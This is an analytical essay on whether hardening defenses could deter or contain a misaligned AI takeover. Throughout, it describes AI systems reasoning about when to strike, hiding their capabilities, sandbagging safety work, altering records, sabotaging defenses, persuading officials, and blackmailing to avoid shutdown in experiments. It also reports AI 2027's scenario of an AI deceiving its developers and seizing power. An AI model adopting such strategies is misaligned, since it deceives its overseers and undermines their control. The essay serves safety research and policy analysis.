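The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that even an AI with alien goals would usually do better by lawful means. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could seek the right to sell its labor, get rich, and buy an enormous number of them. Violent takeover would take a lot of resources and might fail, and other AIs would have their own reasons to resist it. Barnett expects any future war of conquest to have AIs and humans on both sides.

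He also argues that a takeover can be a bad idea for an AI even when it would be easy. Suppose an AI is so productive that it would lawfully end up with 95% of everything it wants, and that war would destroy 10%. Fighting would then leave it with at most 90%, so it would be worse off even if it were certain to win.

Different goals alone don't make war rational. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* points out that standard economic models treat people as caring only about their own ends, but don't generally predict war as a result.

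How much an AI could gain lawfully is central to the dispute. If it expects to get 1% of the world's resources lawfully and values each additional unit equally, its threshold is 1%. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, 1% of the world gives it a tenth of the satisfaction of owning everything, and the threshold rises to 10%. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for AIs that care less about each additional gain. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects a misaligned AI to see almost no worth in its best peaceful option, because its values would hardly overlap with ours.

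Barnett's lawful option also mostly doesn't exist yet. An AI can't legally own property or earn wages, and its developer can retrain it at any time. Even if the law changed, an AI might doubt that governments would let it keep most of the world's wealth.

*AGI & War* questions whether trade would stay attractive. Powerful people now gain from trading with weaker ones because human labor is the most valuable input to production. Labor may lose that position once machines can do the same work more cheaply.

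*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) presents a formal model of an AI that wants zinc and can either buy it or steal it. The AI prefers theft unless it expects punishment, and people will punish it only if doing so would harm them less than tolerating the theft. Hardening can make the threat of punishment believable. People might hesitate to cut off the AI's electricity if that would also shut down hospitals, but giving hospitals their own power supply would remove that reason to hesitate.

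Thompson then considers cases where people have less power. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI has to limit what it takes. If they can neither punish it nor leave, a patient AI still lets them keep enough to stay productive. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish or escape and that doesn't care about the future.

These results depend on the AI wanting what people produce, so they are less reassuring about an AI with its own factories. Also, an AI that rules people and taxes them forever has already taken over, even if it treats them well enough to keep them working.

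Barnett's argument has a similar limit. One commenter described AIs that win people over with a powerful new ideology, or that build factories which legally emit enough heat to eventually boil the oceans. Barnett considered the second case violent, but conceded that his argument doesn't address a peaceful, lawful process in which people voluntarily hand over control. Hardening the world against theft and hacking wouldn't prevent such a handover.

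### Acting now or waiting

An AI can also delay its attempt. If it expects to grow stronger, waiting improves its odds but risks losing the opportunity. *Can the AI afford to wait?* notes that retraining might change the AI's goals, or its developer might abandon it for a better model or because the board has fired the chief executive.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success now and a 50% chance of surviving with its goals intact until a later attempt. T is again 100 and F is 0.

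| What the AI expects | Strike now | Wait, then strike | Cooperate for good | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its later chance will be 60% | 10 | 50% × 60% × 100 = 30 | 20 | Wait |
| New defenses will hold its later chance to 15% | 10 | 50% × 15% × 100 = 7.5 | 20 | Cooperate |
| The same defenses, but cooperating is worth little | 10 | 7.5 | 1 | Strike now |

New defenses cause the AI in the second row to cooperate but the one in the third row to attack. People may still be better off, because the AI in the third row now attacks at once with a 10% chance of taking over, whereas without the defenses it would have waited and had a 30% chance of eventually doing so. But even a failed attack could do damage, which has to be weighed against the lower chance of takeover.

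States whose power is declining face a similar choice, and may start a preventive war because they expect to be in a worse position later. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes the standard bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, and applies it to conflict between people and AIs. In this model, war destroys resources, so some way of dividing them is always better for both sides than fighting. War happens when the two sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal.

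Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 100. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI expects to get 20 from war and people expect 60, so any deal that gives the AI between 20 and 40 is better for both than war.

Now suppose hardening will soon reduce the AI's chance of winning to 5%. People could then expect 85 from a war, so they would have no reason to leave the AI more than 15. The AI can expect 20 by fighting today, so it has reason to attack now unless people can convince it that they will keep giving it at least 20 after they no longer have to.

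*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is mainly about AIs that grow stronger, in which case people have the motive for preventive war. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 100, each would lose 10 in a war whoever won, and the AI's chance of winning is about to rise from 30% to 70%. People can expect 60 from fighting now. If they wait, the AI will insist on at least 60, leaving them at most 40. The paper therefore recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, among other measures. An AI that expects people to reason this way has a motive to hide how capable it is becoming.

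Secret defenses can cause war too. If the AI thinks it has a 40% chance of winning and people know that the real figure is 10%, the AI expects 30 from war and people expect 80. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Defenders therefore have to choose between surprise and deterrence, because a decoy works only if the attacker doesn't recognize it, and a defense can't deter an AI that doesn't know about it.

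The analogy with states has limits. Commenters on the paper objected that there will probably be neither a single AI side nor a single human side, and that a dangerous AI might be no more open to negotiation than a hurricane.

### Would an early failure warn people?

A weak AI that strikes early will probably fail, and people could use the warning to strengthen their defenses or stop building similar systems. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* gives several reasons why an AI might try anyway. Its developers may discard it after testing, it may value success enough to accept a small chance of it, and more capable AIs with different goals may soon overtake it.

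What the AI expects of its successors could also make it hold back. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* argues that an AI has more reason to gamble on a takeover if it expects later AIs to create nothing it values. If it expects a successor to share some of its goals, it may wait and let the successor try. People would then get no warning until a stronger AI attacked.

A patient misaligned AI behaves like a cooperative one until it strikes, so a long quiet period is only limited evidence that an AI is aligned. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is misaligned, and half of all misaligned AIs would strike within a year. After a quiet year, the chance that this AI is misaligned falls to about 5%. If the rest would wait ten years, the chance stays at about 5% through nine more quiet years.

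Failed attempts also come disproportionately from impatient or overconfident AIs. Defenders who stop ten clumsy attacks learn little about how they would do against an AI that waited for better odds.

People might get a warning without an attack by making cooperation more valuable to a misaligned AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. If F is zero in the formula, an offer worth slightly more than a hundredth of a successful takeover would be enough for such an AI. The deal could require the AI to reveal its goals. Redwood Research guesses that an AI's chances of gaining control improve drastically once it can fully automate AI research, so people would then have to offer much more. The AI would also have to believe that people will keep their promise after it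 reveals its goals.

### Do models respond to the chance of getting caught?

No experiment described here tests whether hardening would deter a takeover. The closest experiments involve much smaller offenses and vary either the chance of detection or the punishment.

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* used a scenario in which models had blackmailed a decision-maker to avoid being switched off. Researchers told three models that the chance of an audit was 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. Harmful behavior fell as the stated chance rose, by 18 to 49 percentage points depending on the model. This is the most direct evidence that models can respond to the odds of detection, but an AI facing real defenses would have to estimate those odds itself.

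In the same experiment, threats of harm to others, either layoffs among engineers or the deactivation of other AI agents, made no consistent difference. When the researchers told the models that the scenario was a test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved about as well as it did when the chance of an audit was high, while Claude Opus 4's behavior hardly changed. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. Good behavior in tests may therefore overstate how well deterrence works outside them.

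Monitoring without a stated chance of detection produced different results. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, measured how often five models secretly pursued a misaligned goal across 400 simulated tasks. In one comparison, models received a long-term goal and a hint about how to pursue it. When they also learned that people were monitoring their actions but not their reasoning, the rate of such behavior rose in three models:

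| Model | No monitoring | Actions monitored |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77% | 82% |
| o1 | 71% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 69% |

Monitoring both actions and reasoning made little difference. Ruan and colleagues suggest this may be because mentioning surveillance leads the models to see the situation as a contest. These are older models, and the researchers kept only scenarios that had already led at least one model to scheme, so the rates don't show how often models scheme in ordinary use.

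Two further experiments give little sign that punishment works. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents competed for points by choosing content to post and lost points when a post was removed. They chose harmful content 63% of the time after a removal, compared with 35% after a round without one. The agents that most often choose harmful content also have the most posts removed, so this difference doesn't show that punishment made them worse. But nine of the ten agents in the tournament would have scored higher without their harmful choices, so they weren't maximizing their points.

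*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people contribute tokens to a shared pot. When players could punish each other, contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens among humans but fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among AI agents, at every model size tested.

### AIs that misjudge the odds or don't weigh them

Deterrence depends on what the AI believes about its chances, so an AI that underestimates them might never attack. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* (2023) argues that an early AI may make good predictions where it can easily check the results but bad ones about how people would respond to an unprecedented attack. Competition could also push it to act before rival AIs do. The essay gives a gut estimate of more than 10% for something like this happening. If such an AI believes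 it has a 30% chance of success when hardening has reduced it to 3%, it attacks anyway and probably fails.

Other AIs may not compare expected values at all. Carlsmith assumes they do for the sake of analysis, but calls this far from obvious. An AI might act on habits from training, abandon its plans halfway, or value power for its own sake. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though most of them already had the answer they were looking for, which is hard to explain if they were carefully weighing risks against benefits.

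Changing the incentives may not deter such an AI, but defenses can still block its attacks. Defenders who don't know what kind of AI they face should therefore judge their defenses by the attacks they would block, and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

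## Do defenses still hold when the AI is superintelligent, or trusted to build them?

The main objections to a high containment ceiling are that a superintelligence could get past good defenses in a way nobody foresaw, and that people will probably let AI inside those defenses anyway.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how people might hand power to a misaligned AI. It tells a month-by-month story, which the team presents as its best guess after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team chose 2027 because it considered that the most likely year for AI this capable, although its median estimates were somewhat later.

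### An AI with no reason to escape

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which does this research better than any human. Agent-4's training rewarded success more reliably than honesty. It wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it barely cares what people want. OpenBrain will let it design its own successor as long as it seems trustworthy, so it doesn't try to break out of its data center. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity.

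OpenBrain's monitoring partly works. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when testers add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover. None of this is conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain shuts it down and people stay in control.

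Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice and gains more authority each month. It convinces the American military that only its weapons can match China's, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. By late 2028 the new factories produce a million robots a month. The two AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people believe it serves both nations. When it attacks in 2030, it already controls the robots and has captured the governments.

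Most of the defenses covered so far would have made no difference before that attack, because people had already given the AI the access those defenses are meant to deny. The defenses that mattered were OpenBrain's monitoring and the committee, and they failed because six people discounted a correct warning, though a story can't show how likely such a failure is.

### What Buterin disputes

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin accepts nearly all of this for the sake of argument, although he expects superhuman AI to arrive later. He disputes the last step, in which the AI quickly and easily kills everyone. He thinks people can influence how easy that step is, but that *AI 2027* treats it as fixed.

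Besides arguing for clean air and early detection of disease, he argues that defenders will eventually win in cybersecurity. Once everyone has AI that is excellent at finding bugs, developers can run it on their code before release. He expects bugs to survive where people's intentions are too complicated to state exactly, and in unimportant programs that nobody pays to secure. He thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. The story eventually has 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He argues that if they can't write code without serious flaws, superintelligence is much less powerful than the story depicts.

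That argument holds only if some of those copies work for the defense. Kokotajlo replies that none would. He imagines the leading AI companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that misaligned AIs develop almost all new technology. Kokotajlo doesn't expect Buterin's measures to win the war that followed, even if they prevented a quick defeat. In that scenario, France would still face robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies, even if no AI could hack its power grid.

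This is why Buterin wants local authorities to run physical security. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, doubts that police AIs could resist a national military's AIs. He thinks the military itself might buy AI from several companies, so that no single system commands everything. Kokotajlo expects the United States to refuse, because using several suppliers would slow it in the race with China and officials would already believe that OpenBrain's AI was safe.

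### Routes nobody has thought of

Defenders can prepare only for attacks they can imagine, so Demski gives little weight to arguments that a particular method would fail. *AI 2027* faces a similar problem, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

The objection overlooks that even a superintelligence needs resources. A grandmaster can beat a beginner with moves the beginner never saw coming, but she can't win if she starts with only her king. Defenders can protect the resources that many plans require without knowing the plans.

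Suppose an AI has five routes that nobody has thought of. All of them require computing power, which the AI has a 50% chance of getting. Each route then needs three more steps of its own, and each step has a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one route works is about 24%. If defenders cut the chance of getting computing power to 5%, that chance falls to about 2.4%. Some other defenses also work against unforeseen plans. For example, a switch that physically cuts the power to a machine works whatever the AI wanted the machine for.

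The weakness of this reply is that an unforeseen plan might not need the protected resource. Nobody can list what every possible plan requires, and a trusted AI already has computing power.

Physical limits give people more certain protection, but perhaps only for a while. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed and do the work of 15 million researchers, but they speed up research only about 50-fold because they lack the computing power to run enough experiments. Robots are slower still. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully independent robot economy would at first take about a year to double. At that rate, if it started at 1% of the size of the human economy, it would need almost seven years to catch up. But it might eventually double within weeks, and if it doubled every three weeks, it would need only five months.

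These limits give people time to shut the AI down if they want to. In December 2027, Agent-5 considers an open coup and decides against it, partly because people could probably still "pull the plug". Nobody does, because everyone is pleased with Agent-5.

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, expects that restricting a superintelligence's options won't be enough and that its motives will have to be at least partly good, though he isn't certain. One of his reasons is that people would need superhuman monitoring to block superhuman strategies, and they would have to get it from another AI, which they would also have to trust.

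### Would people notice what an AI left out?

A misaligned AI that helps build the defenses could weaken them. Demski points out that all the best AIs in the scenario are allied, so they could fail to develop whichever technology would stop them, or develop a poor version of it. Carlsmith calls this "differential sabotage", because the AI would do its other work well and undermine only the work that makes people safer. He also worries about "evaluation failures", where people can't tell good safety work from bad even if the AI is honest.

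People can check many defenses more easily than they can check an AI's motives. A laboratory can measure how many particles an air filter removes, and a computer can verify a proof, barring bugs in the checker. But tests detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Viliam, a commenter, imagines an AI that invents a deadly virus and then produces filters that stop every virus except that one. This would be difficult with filters, which catch particles largely by size, but a vaccine or a disease sensor could more easily have such a gap.

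A defense that nobody built is harder to notice. Tom Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and developers could train the AI not to hold back. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort, and that it was unclear how much it would help.

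Kokotajlo thinks a misaligned AI could run many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it, without giving itself away. He argues by analogy that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentration of power, they would be investing in better corporate governance and lobbying to make it mandatory for every company. They aren't, but people don't conclude that the company is evil, because there is no consensus that it obviously should be doing this. In the AI's case, some employees would become suspicious, but too few to change their company's course.

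Finnveden objected that employees have far more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. He compared the employees to the US government and most of civil society acting together, which he thought could influence OpenAI substantially. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted these defenses and distrusted the AI. He had imagined leaders who trusted it and worried about China instead.

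So they largely agree that the check could work if people are already suspicious. How well it works also depends on how many defenses the AI has to suppress. Suppose outside experts have a 30% chance of noticing any one missing defense. An AI that has to suppress a single defense would go unnoticed 70% of the time, but only 17% of the time if it has to suppress five. This is a reason to develop several defenses that could each stop a takeover, even if one looks sufficient.

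Carlsmith's third main worry, "dangerous rogue options", is that there may be no sweet spot where AIs are useful enough for safety work but still unable to take over. This worry applies less to hardening. People already know that they want cleaner air, memory-safe software and DNA screening, and models from 2026 can find serious software flaws and verify small programs, so AIs too weak to take over could do much of the work. The worry applies more to defenses that require new science.

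### Will misaligned AIs stick together?

If several companies build powerful AIs, one AI might expose another's sabotage. But the AIs could also cooperate against people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs of roughly human ability could win if they outnumbered people, had more resources and coordinated.

The treaty between the AIs in *AI 2027* enforces itself, so they don't need to trust each other. Each side gradually replaces its AI with the shared successor. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor.

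Davidson asked why the AIs would make deals only with each other and not with people. A single defector could tell people about the others, and people can back their promises with courts and contracts. An AI that is lying and breaking the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to believe its promises. Finnveden favors offering AIs deals but doubts that this would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks people are unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, and that people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth.

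Hardening reduces how much people would have to offer in such deals. Suppose three AIs plan to divide a world worth 100 equally, and failure would leave them with nothing. If they are certain to win, each expects 33, so people would have to offer one of them more than a third of the world. If defenses cut their chance of success to 30%, each expects only 10, and a reliable offer of 11 would be enough. Davidson adds that an AI that values each additional gain less than the last would accept a smaller share.

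AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. The government has Agent-4 and a rival's model, Elara-3, test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House still decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and has it shut down. In this version, competition gives people useful evidence against Agent-4, but too late to contain it. By the time of the shutdown, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has joined forces with China's leading AI.

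### Defenders who have to obey the law

A defensive AI that finds a rogue copy on someone else's server usually needs the owner's permission or legal authority to delete it, and the legal requirements may differ from country to country. The rogue copy won't observe these limits. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers, but those powers would be dangerous if the AIs were themselves misaligned or if someone took control of them.

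This is less of a problem for hardening than for hunting down rogue AIs, because an organization can repair its own software without anyone's permission. The law is also little help against an AI that gains power legally. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, so a law-abiding defender would have no legal grounds to stop it for most of the story.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes included legal and political reluctance in a broader argument against relying on defense. AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AIs with broad abilities comparable to a person's. According to an AI-generated abstract of the piece, good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because attack is easier than defense, people wouldn't trust the good AGIs enough, and the defenders would lack resources. Better cybersecurity, global coordination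 and a more resilient society would probably not be enough.

In the abstract, Byrnes lists drastic alternatives, including forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that people can't correct, but he considers even these unlikely to happen. An AI that people can't correct wouldn't be held back by timid or slow human supervisors, but nobody could fix a mistake its developers had made in its goals. Byrnes's conclusion also depends on how far attack is ahead of defense, which differs between domains. It is more convincing for engineered disease than for a small program with a valid proof.

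### Can anything harden people against persuasion?

A trusted AI also needs people to keep trusting it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI already is. In most of the experiments, people discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Participants weren't told which they were talking to.

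The AIs moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and could win £1,000. After coaching that let them practice against the AI, they reached nearly 10. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. In a separate experiment on donating part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

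AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Websites could impose similar limits on accounts they don't recognize, but the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and officials who use an AI adviser want long, fast answers.

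Other defenses look weaker. Earlier research cited in the study found that labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. Participants were also bad at recognizing false claims. A fact-checking tool could help them, but true claims were about as persuasive as false ones, so an AI could still mislead people by choosing which true claims to make.

Time provides some protection. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an AI adviser talks to the same officials every day, and the study did not test repeated conversations. Some decisions, such as giving an AI control of a network, also take only a moment and are hard to reverse.

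Limiting what one persuaded person can do therefore seems more promising. Among participants who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If an AI could win approval for a dangerous action at the same rate, it would succeed 23% of the time when two people had to agree and 2.5% of the time when five did. These figures are illustrative, because the study didn't ask anyone to approve anything dangerous. The protection would be much weaker if all five relied on the same AI for advice.

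The loyal personal AIs that Buterin favors could also analyze what a more capable AI tells their owners. He thinks it might be enough in a short crisis if politicians, civil servants and key company staff each had one. Kokotajlo again objects that nobody in the scenario could supply a trustworthy one. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI can be expected to stay ahead, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots.

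Even strong resistance to manipulation might not have saved the people in AI 2027. The story deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. Agent-5 succeeds through ordinary lobbying and good advice, and by telling leaders what many of them already believe.

### What each side would have to show

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin, and later Davidson, to write their own scenarios. He asked Buterin for a page on the defenses people could start building now, a page on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by about 2035 even though leaders trust them. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the tools for resisting persuasion, because by the time anyone can build them, OpenBrain's AI might already be working to undermine the builders.

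A plausible story would answer part of the challenge, but optimists also need evidence that their checks work against an AI that is trying to defeat them. Researchers could have one AI secretly weaken a set of defenses, or leave one out, and see whether reviewers with a less capable AI notice. The test should give the reviewers good reason to trust the first AI, because that is the situation Kokotajlo fears.

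Pessimists would have to say at what level of capability they expect defenses to fail. Even if a superintelligence could get past any defense, better defenses might still contain the AIs that come before it. Pessimists would also need to explain how an escaped AI would get around the need for computing power, money and physical help. Their case is simpler for a trusted AI, but they still have to show that people would keep giving it power after warnings like the ones OpenBrain received.

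## Can defenses be deployed before they are needed?

If developers keep building more capable AIs, one of them will eventually pass any containment ceiling that lies below superintelligence. Hardening then only delays the danger. How much that helps depends on how long the delay lasts and whether people can deploy the defenses in time.

### From a higher ceiling to months

METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

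Suppose an AI could take over once its time horizon reached a certain length, and hardening multiplies that length by k. If time horizons double every d months, hardening delays the danger by

log₂(k) × d months

| Hardening factor (k) | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 2 | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
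| 16 | 4 | 12 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 20 months | 27 months | 47 months |

Because AI capability grows exponentially, even large improvements in defense provide fairly little extra time. Hardening by a factor of 100 protects for only about three times as long as hardening by a factor of four.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time for AI time horizons of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. It corrected a calculation error in March, so the true figure may be somewhat longer.

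Doublings may also be getting faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models have improved on a capability index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the same speedup applied to task length, a doubling that used to take seven months would take less than four.

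METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The writer Ramez Naam cites two economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but this doesn't rule out other kinds of spending.

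If AI keeps speeding up its own development, hardening can delay the danger for only a limited time. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Two doublings then take 7.2 months, ten take about 18, and no number of doublings takes more than 20. Hardening therefore couldn't delay the danger by more than 20 months, however many doublings it adds before AI becomes dangerous.

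### Why task length is a poor measure of the danger

Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to take over, or whether such a threshold exists. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons in other kinds of work could differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within METR's tasks, length doesn't fully determine whether a model succeeds. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third.

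The tasks also lack much of what would make a takeover hard. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of them involves other agents and very few punish mistakes. An AI attempting a takeover would face people trying to stop it, and one mistake could expose it.

The measurements are also imprecise for the most capable models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range covers almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, while fourfold hardening would gain only eight months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder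 to measure.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AIs reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. That gap is a little over five doublings, so the danger could be almost two years further away than benchmarks suggest, even if task lengths double every four months.

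Naam's case is strongest for attacks that have to work the first time. An AI that can retry without anyone noticing doesn't need 80% reliability, and at lower success rates the same companies' AIs do much better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which implies that the length of task they could do at that level of reliability doubled in less than seven months.

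### How long it takes to install a defense

Some defenses spread in days, but others take longer than the whole delay in the calculation above.

| Defense | Real case | Speed or status |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | PHP, October 2026 | About 30% of identifiable vulnerable services fixed in nine days |
| Safer new code | Rust in Android | Six years to bring memory errors from over 70% of vulnerabilities to under 20% |
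| Rewriting old code | Image and font readers in Chromium | Individual components replaced, most old code still in use |
| Verified systems | The seL4 kernel | About 20 person-years for the original proof |
| Protective stockpiles | Powered respirators | No suitable mask in production in 2022 |
| Air treatment in buildings | Far-UVC lamps | Worked in laboratories by 2022, effect on the spread of disease not yet shown |
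| Payment and customer rules | US identity checks for cloud customers | Proposed in 2024, not enacted |

AI could shorten the time needed for the rows that are mostly programming, as it already has for small proofs. It can do less to speed up manufacturing, construction and legislation. The American rules on DNA screening began with an executive order in May 2025 and take full effect in October 2027, 29 months later. In that time, AI time horizons will grow about 150-fold if they double every four months, or about 18-fold if they double every seven.

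Most of the slowest defenses in the table are biological. Since the ceiling depends on the easiest route still open, rushing to secure software could leave the ceiling at the level where a biological attack becomes possible. Moulange explains in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that catching up is hard in biology because defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens, any of which an attacker could choose.

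Moulange sees more promise in tools that trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory it came from, because they deter attackers without helping them. But a rogue AI may have no laboratory of its own and no country to retaliate against, so these tools are a better defense against human attackers than against a rogue AI.

He also warns against treating a new tool as a defense. Researchers may publish software that they say will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers want it or can fit it into their work. He proposes randomized trials of how much AI helps professional defenders, like those that measure how much it helps beginners in the laboratory.

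### Toner's adaptation buffer

Defenders often get some warning, because the most capable models are usually private at first. Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for adaptation, arguing that controlling which systems people build gets harder as more developers can build them.

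Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why the buffer eventually runs out. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

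Toner would lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, by delaying the capability's release and forecasting it earlier. If experts foresee a capability six months before a leading developer has it, and an open-weight model matches it 12 months after that, defenders have 18 months. Toner says open models follow private ones by "months or years", so the buffer could be much shorter or longer than in this example.

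Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders early access to models that are good at hacking. This has helped the defenders find flaws, but users benefit only when they install the fixes. The limits on access also did not cover the DeepSeek model behind the PaperCut attacks.

Early access has also failed to reach some of the people who need it. Moulange writes that many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had received no special access from any major AI company. Academics he knew waited months longer than paying customers for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Governments would have to change their procurement rules and computer systems before their own scientists could use the newest models.

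The buffer helps defenders against people who get a capability late, but not against the first AI to have it. In the example above, defenders would have 18 months to prepare for an attacker with an open-weight model, but only the six months that forecasting provides to prepare for the developer's own misaligned AI. Toner says that her argument isn't about AI takeover and that she is much less confident adaptation would work there.

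In the incidents of summer 2026, keeping a model from the public did not protect the organizations it attacked during its developer's tests. Outsiders may not know how capable the leading models are. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October, and the public found out in November.

### Who pays for defenses nobody needs yet?

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to relying on defensive AI on the grounds that people rarely build defenses before they need them. The record mostly supports him, since companies tend to spend more on security only after someone attacks them.

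Unusually, Google adopted Rust for Android years before AI agents could break into computer systems, and the change also made its programmers faster. Companies are likely to pay for defenses that save them money immediately. Governments or donors have to pay for most others, because stockpiled respirators, for example, earn nothing until there is a pandemic.

Deploying defenses early does not always require enormous sums. Kevin Esvelt estimated in 2022 that respirators would cost $300 per person. At that price, equipping the tenth of Americans who keep essential services running would cost about $10 billion, though the stockpile would first need a manufacturer.

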